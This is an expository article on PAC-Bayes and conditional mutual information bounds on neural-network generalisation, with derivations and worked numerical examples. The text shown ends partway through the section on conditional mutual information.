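# PAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information Bounds on Generalisation in Neural Networks

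## What a generalisation bound says, and why neural networks are hard to bound

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on how badly a predictor learned from examples can perform on new ones. Such bounds are the main product of statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the early 1970s. The classical bounds are too loose to be useful for neural networks. For a network that misclassifies 2% of images, for example, they might guarantee only that the error rate is at most several hundred per cent. Two newer families of bounds do better. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") have given meaningful numerical guarantees for networks with millions of weights. Conditional mutual information bounds depend on how much a learning algorithm's output reveals about its training data. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström,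 Durisi and colleagues, 2023) presents the two as branches of a single theory.

### The learning problem

Suppose the task is to label photographs. An example z pairs an input x, here an image, with its correct label y. The examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from an unknown probability distribution D. A learner is any procedure that takes a sample of n examples and returns a predictor h, a rule that assigns a label to every input. One such learner is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, which adjusts the weights step by step on small random batches of examples. A loss ℓ(h, z) between 0 and 1 scores the predictor on one example. The most common choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

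The population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the training sample:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)]  and  R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, zᵢ)

The difference R(h) − R̂(h) is the generalisation gap. A network that mislabels 0.5% of its training images and 2% of new ones has a gap of 1.5 percentage points. We can calculate R̂(h) but not R(h), because the data distribution D is unknown. A bound on the gap lets us use R̂(h) to put an upper limit on R(h).

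A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so a bound comes with a confidence level δ and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. At δ = 0.05, the bound fails for at most one sample in twenty. If the bound depends only on quantities one can compute, its value is a certificate for the predictor. Some theorems limit only the average gap over all possible samples. Hellström and colleagues distinguish these from high-probability bounds because a practitioner has one sample and wants a statement about the predictor trained on it.

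These bounds assume i.i.d. data. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. In his example of forecasting rain from barometer readings, the assumption holds only approximately, and only if the days are far apart.

### The held-out bound

The simplest certificate comes from examples that the learner never receives. The learner commits to h, and then someone tests h on m fresh examples and counts k errors. Each test behaves like a coin that lands on "error" with probability R(h), so k follows a binomial distribution. The held-out bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. Langford describes it as essentially perfectly tight. A looser version fits on one line:

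R(h) ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Suppose a network makes 200 errors on 10,000 test examples, and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 and the square root is 0.0122, so the certificate is 2% + 1.22% = 3.22%.

That formula adds the same margin whatever the error rate, which is wasteful when errors are rare. A sharper one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P. It averages, under Q, the logarithm of how much more probable Q makes each outcome than P does:

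KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

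The observed error rate k/m and the true error rate R(h) can be treated as two such coins. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the true rate is higher than the observed one, their divergence KL(k/m ‖ R(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. The certificate is the largest value of R(h) that satisfies this inequality.

| Form of the held-out bound (m = 10,000, δ = 0.05) | 200 errors | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 3.22% | 1.22% |
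| KL | 2.36% | 0.03% |
| Exact binomial | 2.25% | 0.03% |

Ten thousand held-out examples are enough to certify the error of a network with 2% test error to within a quarter of a percentage point, whatever its size or architecture. This is the benchmark for any certificate computed from training data. The drawback is that held-out data cannot be used to train the predictor. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, put the share of data that practitioners usually reserve for testing at 10 to 35%.

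### Bounds that count weights

On the training sample the coin argument breaks down, because the learner picked h for doing well on exactly those examples. Among many predictors, some will look good by luck. The classical remedy is a guarantee that covers every predictor the learner could have returned. If there are N of them, one applies the square-root bound to each at confidence level δ/N. The N failure probabilities then sum to at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in the class satisfies

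R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and estimate its error introduces a ln N term into the bound, where N is the number of possible hypotheses. A network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^(32W) settings, so ln N is about 22W.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 MNIST images. The network had one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights. Its test error was 1.8%, but counting weights as above gives a limit of about 975%. This bound is vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as larger than the maximum possible loss. The count could give a bound below 100% only with at least eleven examples per weight.

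Counting 32-bit settings is crude, since many settings give the same predictor. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is based on distinct behaviours instead. A class of two-way classifiers shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split the three points of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to the VC dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the known example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α and infinite VC dimension.

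If a class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap of every predictor in it is at most √( C(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) for some constant C, whatever the distribution D. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that d grows at most like W·L·log W for networks with L layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They also built networks that nearly reach this limit by storing labels in the binary digits of the weights and reading them out with the layers. For the MNIST network, Dziugaite and Roy computed an upper limit on d of 26 million. With n = 55,000, this gives a bound on the gap of about 22, or 2,200%, even with C = 1.

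A better estimate of d would not make the method work. Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of weights. Suppose a class shatters 2n points and D spreads its probability evenly over them. A sample of size n contains at most half of the points, so some predictor in the class is right on the whole sample and wrong on every other point. Its empirical risk is zero and its population risk is at least one half. No bound that covers every predictor and every distribution can be small in this case. On MNIST, a network with 72 hidden units already has 56,448 weights in its first layer, more than the 55,000 training images.

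### Training on random labels

SGD may reach only a small part of what the architecture can express, which would make a network's effective capacity far smaller than its nominal capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which fall into ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a learner with small effective capacity should have failed to fit even the training set.

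| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. None of these runs used explicit regularisation, meaning methods such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that practitioners use against overfitting. The true-label column therefore also shows that networks can generalise without it. Using both weight decay and random cropping of the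 images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points with d coordinates. The proof projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then places one unit's threshold just before each point. Each successive point along the line activates one more unit, whose output weight can be set to produce the right label. For CIFAR-10 this takes only 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

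With random labels, the generalisation gap was about 90 points. Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and n has the same value for real and random labels. To hold for the random labels, it must be at least about 90%, which makes it useless for the real ones. This rules out useful bounds based on VC dimension or on uniform stability, which is the largest change in loss that removing or replacing one training example can cause. It does not rule out bounds that depend on the actual labels or on the learned weights.

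If even the best possible predictor errs on a fraction q of examples, a predictor with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it was trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that gap bounds are vacuous for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. That does not follow from the inequality, since a gap bound of 12% would be an excellent certificate where no predictor can get below 10% error. The inequality does rule out a gap bound that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

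Later work extended the random-label test to measure how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style language models on random data and found that they store about 3.6 bits per weight before they saturate. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment on a different family of small transformers gave 0.78 bits per weight. In both studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bit per weight of the small Inception network. If capacities per weight are even roughly comparable across architectures, that network could have memorised more than these labels.

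### Mutual information

A complexity measure that survives the random-label test must register what a learner did with its particular data. Mutual information is one candidate. It measures how much knowing one random quantity reveals about another, as the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = KL( P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y) )

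Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a report of it that is right 90% of the time. The two outcomes where X and Y agree have probability 0.45 each, and the two where they disagree have probability 0.05 each. If X and Y were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is 0.37 nats, the same as the divergence between the biased and the fair coin above, because learning X changes Y from a fair coin to one with a 90% chance of matching X. A perfect report would give ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and a report unrelated to the flip would give zero.

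If X is the training sample and Y is the predictor, their mutual information measures how much the learner extracted from its data. Hellström and colleagues point out that this measure is infinite whenever Y is a continuous quantity computed deterministically from X. Conditional mutual information avoids this problem by measuring something narrower. PAC-Bayes bounds use KL divergence directly, to compare the learned distribution over predictors with a prior.

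### Slow and fast rates

Most bounds consist of the empirical risk plus a penalty that depends on the ratio of some complexity to n. The complexity may be ln N, a VC dimension, a KL divergence or a mutual information. In a slow-rate bound, the penalty scales with the square root of the ratio. In a fast-rate bound, it shrinks more quickly, at best in proportion to the ratio itself. With complexity 600 and n = 60,000, the ratio is 0.01, so, ignoring constants, the slow penalty is 10 percentage points and the fast one is 1 point. If the complexity stays fixed, four times as much data reduces the slow penalty to 5 points and the fast one to a quarter of a point. The slow penalty would need six million examples to reach 1 point.

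The table of held-out bounds already contains both rates. With no errors, the exact limit is about ln(1/δ)/m, while the square-root form stays at √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), forty times larger at m = 10,000. The reason is variance. If the true error rate is p, the observed rate fluctuates by about √(p(1 − p)/m), which dwindles as p approaches zero. One of Langford's approximations displays the passage from one rate to the other:

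R(h) ≤ k/m + √( 2(k/m) ln(1/δ) / m ) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m

The middle term shrinks as the observed error falls, leaving the fast term. Similarly, Hellström and colleagues note that VC bounds improve from 1/√n to 1/n if some predictor in the class has zero population risk.

A fast rate doesn't help when the complexity exceeds n. For the MNIST network, the ratio of VC dimension to sample size was about 473 and its square root was about 22, so the fast-rate formula would give a looser bound.

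### Certifying and explaining

People want a generalisation bound to certify a particular predictor, by putting a trustworthy limit on its error, and to explain why learning from a finite sample worked. The held-out bound only certifies. It applies equally to a neural network and a lookup table, so it doesn't explain why either of them generalises.

An explanation of generalisation needs a property of the learner, the data or the predictor, and a theorem showing that this property makes the gap between training and test error small. Classical theory had this for small hypothesis classes, where the simplicity of the class implies a small gap. Dziugaite and Roy argue that the bound must also be nonvacuous, because an error bound above 100% does not guarantee any generalisation, even if it rises and falls with the test error.

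Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that nonvacuous bounds are enough to explain generalisation. Some PAC-Bayes bounds rely on a network compressing well under a chosen prior, and these are tight only if networks that compress well also fit the data. Whether they do depends on the task, and the theorem doesn't explain it. On this view, such bounds are some progress, but we still need to explain why real data suit the prior.

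In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try both to certify that a network generalises and to explain why. Their certificate comes within 8.0 points of the test error of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It is the sum of three measured quantities, the largest of which is the error of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the network's last hidden layer. To test whether that quantity matters causally, they trained networks while destroying the grouping of classes in that layer. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but generalisation disappeared. The case for the explanation rests on this intervention, which the certificate does not require.

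## How a PAC-Bayes bound is derived

Bounds that count predictors give each of the N predictors an equal share, δ/N, of the allowed failure probability. The shares need not be equal. Suppose we fix a probability distribution P over a finite or countable class before seeing any data, and apply the square-root bound to each predictor h at confidence level δ·P(h). The failure probabilities still sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

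R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes this as perhaps the simplest example of a PAC-Bayesian theorem. The distribution P is the prior. A predictor with P(h) = 1/1,000 contributes ln(1/P(h)) ≈ 6.9 nats to the bound's complexity term, regardless of how many other predictors the class contains. As in Bayesian statistics, the prior can encode a guess about which predictors will suit the task. The bound holds even if the guess is wrong, but a poor guess makes it loose.

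This version fails for networks with real-valued weights, because a continuous prior gives every single setting of the weights probability zero, and ln(1/P(h)) is then infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore apply to a distribution Q over predictors, the posterior, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. The resulting predictor is stochastic: it draws a fresh h from Q for each prediction. Its risks are averages over Q:

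R(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[R(h)]  and  R̂(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[R̂(h)]

The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes KL(Q‖P). If P is uniform over a million predictors and Q is uniform over a thousand of them, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, half the 13.8 nats for a single predictor. A learner needs less information from its data if any of many good predictors will do than if it must find a particular one.

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds a year later. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) presents them as an alternative to the VC dimension for classes with continuous parameters. John Langford and Matthias Seeger then replaced the square root in McAllester's bound with a KL divergence between error rates, and Andreas Maurer sharpened their result in 2004. Over the same years, Olivier Catoni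 developed a linear form using ideas from statistical mechanics.

### The proof

The linear form has the shortest proof. The version here follows *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) and assumes losses between 0 and 1.

Take one fixed predictor h. Its n training losses are independent and have mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, gives for every λ > 0

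E_S[ exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) )

where E_S averages over training samples. The exponential gives large gaps an enormous weight, so a small average means that large gaps are rare. With n = 60,000 and λ = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 8. A gap of 5 percentage points would contribute e⁵⁰, so the probability of a gap that large is at most about 8e⁻⁵⁰.

Now draw h from the prior. The inequality holds for each h, so it also holds on average over P, and since P is the same for every sample we can take the two averages in either order:

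E_S[ X ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ),  where X = E_{h∼P}[ exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) ) ]

The number X depends only on the sample. It is large when many of the predictors that the prior gives weight to have a lower loss on the sample than on the population.

The learner uses Q, however, and X is an average under P. The step from one to the other is the change of measure. For any bounded function f of the predictor, and any Q and P,

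E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P}[e^{f(h)}]

Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general version. To see why it holds, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q, with weights P(h)/Q(h). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln E_P[e^f] ≥ ln E_Q[ (P/Q)·e^f ] ≥ E_Q[ f − ln(Q/P) ] = E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P)

The inequality limits how much weight a posterior can put on predictors that have very low prior probability. Let f equal 100 on a set of predictors with prior probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ and zero elsewhere. A posterior with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the prior can give that set a probability of at most (10 + ln 2)/100, or about 11%. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a family of such inequalities for the probabilities of events. These inequalities are tighter than the best earlier ones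 for several other divergences, but only match them for KL divergence.

The last ingredient is Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, X ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ. Setting f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) in the change of measure gives

λ( R(Q) − R̂(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln X ≤ KL(Q‖P) + λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ)

and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound:

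R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8n)

### Any posterior, but not any prior

The proof uses probability only to control X. When X is small, the remaining steps are algebra and hold for every Q, including one the learner chose by studying the sample or trying a thousand alternatives. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) makes this explicit by taking the supremum over all posteriors inside the expectation over samples. The bound therefore holds for whichever posterior the learner settles on, even if it is not the best one.

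Unlike Q, the prior P cannot depend on the training sample, because we could swap the two averages only if P was the same for every sample. Suppose someone trained a network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels until it fitted all of them, and then chose a prior that puts all its weight on that network. The empirical risk would be zero, and setting Q = P would make the divergence zero too. At δ = 0.05, the formula would then give an upper limit of 0.55% on the error of a network whose true error is about 90%.

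The prior may depend on the data distribution, even though nobody knows it. Let Q̄ be the average of the learner's posterior over all possible samples. Catoni splits the expected cost into two parts:

E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P)

The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, averaged over samples, is the sum of two terms. The first is the mutual information between the sample and the learned predictor, and the second is the KL divergence between the average posterior Q̄ and the prior. The second term is zero when the prior is Q̄, so no prior gives a smaller average divergence. Practitioners cannot compute Q̄, but they can approximate it by training a prior on examples that they leave out of the bound.

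A bound on R(Q) applies to the stochastic predictor. The bound doubles for a majority vote under Q, because at least half the weight of Q must be wrong wherever the vote is wrong. Alquier also proves a version for a single predictor h drawn from Q, in which ln(Q(h)/P(h)) replaces the divergence. Hellström and colleagues point out that such single-draw bounds no longer hold for all posteriors at once.

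### Three forms of the bound

Other choices of exponential in the first step lead to other bounds. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) builds on a general theorem by Pascal Germain, Alexandre Lacasse, François Laviolette and Mario Marchand. It starts from a convex function Δ(q, p) that measures how far an empirical risk q lies from a population risk p. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

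Δ( R̂(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ (1/n) · [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( M/δ ) ],  where M = E_S E_{h∼P}[ exp( n·Δ(R̂(h), R(h)) ) ]

Three choices of Δ give the standard forms. One of them is the binary KL divergence, the divergence between two coins that already appeared in the held-out bound:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

| Form | Δ(q, p) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester (square root) | 2(p − q)² | R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ) |
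| Maurer–Seeger (binary KL) | kl(q‖p) | kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n |
| Catoni (linear) | (λ/n)(p − q) | R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n) |

The table gives the square-root form with modern constants. McAllester's 2003 theorem has ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 in the numerator and 2n − 1 in the denominator, which makes little difference for large n.

The term 2√n comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. For error rates, M has a convenient property. A predictor with error rate p makes k errors with probability C(n,k)·pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of n. The exponential of n·kl(k/n‖p) has exactly pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ in its denominator, so p cancels, leaving

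M = Σₖ C(n,k) · (k/n)ᵏ · (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each of the n + 1 terms is a probability, so M is at most n + 1 for any predictors and data. Maurer shows that M lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. This replaces the ln(2n) in the earlier theorem with ln(2√n). In Maurer's example with n = 10,000, the change lowers the bound's failure probability from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

The square-root form follows from the binary KL form by Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². The binary KL form is therefore always at least as tight, and it is much tighter when the empirical risk is close to 0 or 1.

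The linear form has a free parameter, λ, which Catoni calls an inverse temperature by analogy with physics. Its best value is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), but this depends on the data through Q, and the proof requires λ to be fixed before the data are seen. The usual solution is to fix a short list of allowed values in advance and divide δ among them. The list often consists of the powers of e between 1 and n. At n = 60,000 there are twelve, so dividing δ equally increases the ln(1/δ) term by ln 12 ≈ 2.5 nats. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, identify two published bounds that are incorrect because their proofs optimised λ without accounting for its dependence on the data.

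Catoni's 2007 monograph has a sharper version for error rates. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation for coin flips. With β = λ/n,

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −βR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / ( 1 − e^{−β} )

At the best β, this equals the binary KL bound without its ln(2√n) term. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) similarly describes Maurer's bound as behaving like a linear bound that holds for all β simultaneously, in exchange for that extra term. At n = 60,000, the term is 6.2 nats.

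### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed λ, the only part of Catoni's linear bound that depends on the posterior is R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. We can find its exact minimiser. Define the Gibbs posterior by reweighting the prior according to training loss:

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·exp(−λR̂(h)) / Z,  where Z = E_{h∼P}[exp(−λR̂(h))]

Writing out the definition of the divergence from any Q to Q_λ gives KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) + λR̂(Q) + ln Z, and therefore

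R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z + (1/λ) KL(Q‖Q_λ)

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q_λ. A small λ keeps the Gibbs posterior close to the prior, and a very large λ concentrates it on the predictors with the lowest training loss. McAllester proved that a Gibbs posterior also minimises the square-root bound when the class is finite, although the λ that achieves this depends on the posterior's divergence from the prior.

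Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with n = 500 and two predictors, one with no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of one half, so its average empirical risk is 25%. At λ = 100 the Gibbs posterior puts nearly all its weight on the predictor with no training errors. The bound is then 6.2%, the sum of 0.007 for the divergence, 0.030 for the confidence level and 0.025 for λ/(8n). A prior concentrated on a single predictor with 10% training error would give 15.5%, even though its average empirical risk is much lower. A prior can include many bad predictors without raising the bound much, if it also gives reasonable weight to a good one.

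For a neural network, Z is an average over all settings of the weights, which nobody can compute exactly. Researchers therefore usually minimise the same bound over a simpler family of posteriors, most often Gaussians.

### The cost of Gaussian weights

Let the prior draw each weight i independently from a Gaussian with mean wᵢ and standard deviation σ, and let the posterior draw it from a Gaussian with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. The divergence is then a sum over the weights:

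KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ [ (mᵢ − wᵢ)²/(2σ²) + ½( sᵢ²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/sᵢ²) ) ]

The squared term grows as a weight moves away from its prior mean, with distance measured in units of the prior's standard deviation σ. A move of one σ adds half a nat to the KL divergence, and two σ adds 2 nats. This is a reason to centre the prior on a network's random initial weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did, because trained weights usually lie closer to their starting point than to zero.

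The remaining terms penalise precision. They vanish when sᵢ = σ and grow like ln(σ/sᵢ) as the posterior narrows, so they add 1.8 nats for a weight whose posterior standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's. Alquier (2024), in *PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains the logarithm with uniform distributions. If the prior is uniform on a ball of radius C in d dimensions and the posterior is uniform on a smaller ball of radius ε inside it, the divergence is the log of the ratio of their volumes, d·ln(C/ε).

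Specifying the weights precisely makes the KL divergence large because every weight adds its own term. For the MNIST network with 471,000 weights, a total of 6,000 nats would allow an average of only 0.013 nats per weight. If no mean moved and the learner narrowed every weight equally, s could be no smaller than 0.89σ. If the spreads stayed at σ, the typical weight could move by only 0.16σ. A good posterior must therefore leave most weights as noisy as they are under the prior and narrow only those that matter. This is possible near a flat minimum, a region of weight space where the training loss barely changes as the weights vary.

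### A worked example

Consider a stochastic network with n = 60,000 training examples, an empirical risk R̂(Q) of 2%, a divergence of 6,000 nats and δ = 0.05. The logarithmic term is ln(2√60,000/0.05) ≈ 9.2, so the budget is

B = (6,000 + 9.2)/60,000 ≈ 0.1002 nats per example

The square-root form gives 0.02 + √(B/2) = 0.02 + 0.224, a certificate of 24.4%.

The binary KL form requires the largest p for which kl(0.02‖p) is at most B. As *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) notes, there is no explicit formula for this p, so one finds it numerically. The search is easy because the divergence rises steadily as p moves up from 2%:

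| Candidate p | kl(0.02‖p) | Within the budget of 0.1002? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0121 | yes |
| 10% | 0.0513 | yes |
| 15% | 0.0992 | yes |
| 20% | 0.1528 | no |
| 24.4% | 0.2043 | no |

Halving the interval between 15% and 20% a few times gives a bound of 15.1%. The square-root bound is 24.4%, where the divergence is twice the allowed value. The square-root bound is looser because Pinsker's inequality uses the variance of a fair coin for every error rate.

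Explicit approximations to the inverse are convenient during training because they can be differentiated. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* uses the smaller of R̂(Q) + √(B/2) and R̂(Q) + B + √(B(B + 2R̂(Q))). Here the second is smaller, but it gives 23.9%, far above the 15.1% from numerical inversion, so it is worth inverting the divergence numerically for the final certificate, whatever formula was used in training. Catoni's linear form gives 24.5% with the best λ on the list of powers of e, and Catoni's sharper version gives 15.1% if the β fixed in advance happens to be the best one.

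The 6,000 nats of divergence make up nearly all of the budget. Maurer names Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof, but reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only 10.8 nats and raises the certificate by less than 0.02 percentage points. For the certificate to fall to 3% at the same empirical risk, the divergence would have to be at most 107 nats in the binary KL form and less than 3 nats in the square-root form.

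### Zero training error

Suppose every predictor that the posterior can draw classifies the whole training sample correctly, so that R̂(Q) = 0. The binary divergence reduces to kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), which has an explicit inverse:

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^{−B} ≤ B = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks like 1/n because, as with the held-out bound, the observed error rate fluctuates little when errors are rare. With the same 6,000 nats, the binary KL form gives 9.5% and the square-root form 22.4%. If n rose to 240,000 and the divergence stayed the same, the two forms would give 2.5% and 11.2%.

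Stochastic networks rarely reach zero training error, although ordinary ones often do. The bound uses the average error over all the networks that Q can draw, and a Gaussian Q gives positive probability to every region of weight space, including regions where the network makes mistakes. With the same budget, an empirical risk of 0.1% raises the certificate only from 9.5% to 10.0%, but a risk of 2% raises it to 15.1%. If R̂(Q) stays at 2% as n grows, the gap between the certificate and R̂(Q) shrinks only like 1/√n. Faster rates at nonzero training error require further assumptions about the losses.

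Shrinking the noise can reduce the error, but once s is well below σ, each halving of s adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per weight to the divergence. For the MNIST network, halving all the noise adds about 326,000 nats, six times the number of training images. Removing the noise makes the divergence infinite. To keep it finite, a deterministic network needs a prior that gives positive probability to individual settings of the weights, such as one that favours short descriptions.

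## How conditional mutual information bounds generalisation

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns the one sample that the learner received. For the average generalisation gap over all possible samples, the KL divergence becomes a mutual information. This idea came from the study of data analysis, where analysts who search a dataset for something to report tend to pick results that look good by chance. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), Daniel Russo and James Zou bounded this bias by the mutual information between the data and the analyst's choice, and suggested an information budget that each further query reduces. Xu and Raginsky (2017) extended the argument to learners that choose among infinitely many predictors in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

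### The mutual information bound

Let S be the training sample and h the predictor that the learner outputs. For a loss between 0 and 1,

E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ √( I(S;h) / (2n) )

This follows from the PAC-Bayes proof in a few lines. For every sample, λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln X, and X has an average of at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Now average both sides over samples. The average of ln X is at most the logarithm of the average of X, so

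E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ E_S[KL(Q‖P)] / λ + λ/(8n)

The confidence level δ no longer appears. We can also choose the best λ, because the average divergence does not vary with the sample. By Catoni's split of the average divergence, the best prior is Q̄, which reduces the average divergence to I(S;h). Setting λ = √(8n·I(S;h)) then gives the mutual information bound. This bound is therefore a PAC-Bayes bound in expectation with the best possible prior.

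Even with that prior, the divergence can be infinite. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the example of a learner that estimates the mean of a Gaussian by averaging its sample, with squared error as the loss. In one dimension with variance 1, the average gap is exactly 2/n, or about 0.00003 for 60,000 examples. But I(S;h) is infinite, as it is for any continuous output that the sample determines completely.

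### The supersample

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that one example carries infinite information if the data are continuous, yet a learner that reveals one of its training examples has hardly overfitted. They therefore measure how well someone could use the learner's output to pick the training examples out of a list, which is easier than reconstructing them without one.

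Draw 2n examples from D and arrange them in n pairs. This list is the supersample, Z̃. For each pair i, a fair coin Uᵢ picks one member for training, and the other member is the ghost example. The learner receives the n chosen examples, which are i.i.d. draws from D as before, and outputs h. The conditional mutual information of the learner is

CMI = I(h; U | Z̃)

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between the algorithm's output and the n coin flips, calculated separately for each supersample and then averaged. The ghost examples exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them.

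Suppose someone has a trained network and 60,000 pairs of photographs, and must identify which photograph in each pair the network trained on. Privacy researchers call this a membership attack. In *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) used CMI to derive a minimum error rate for every such attack.

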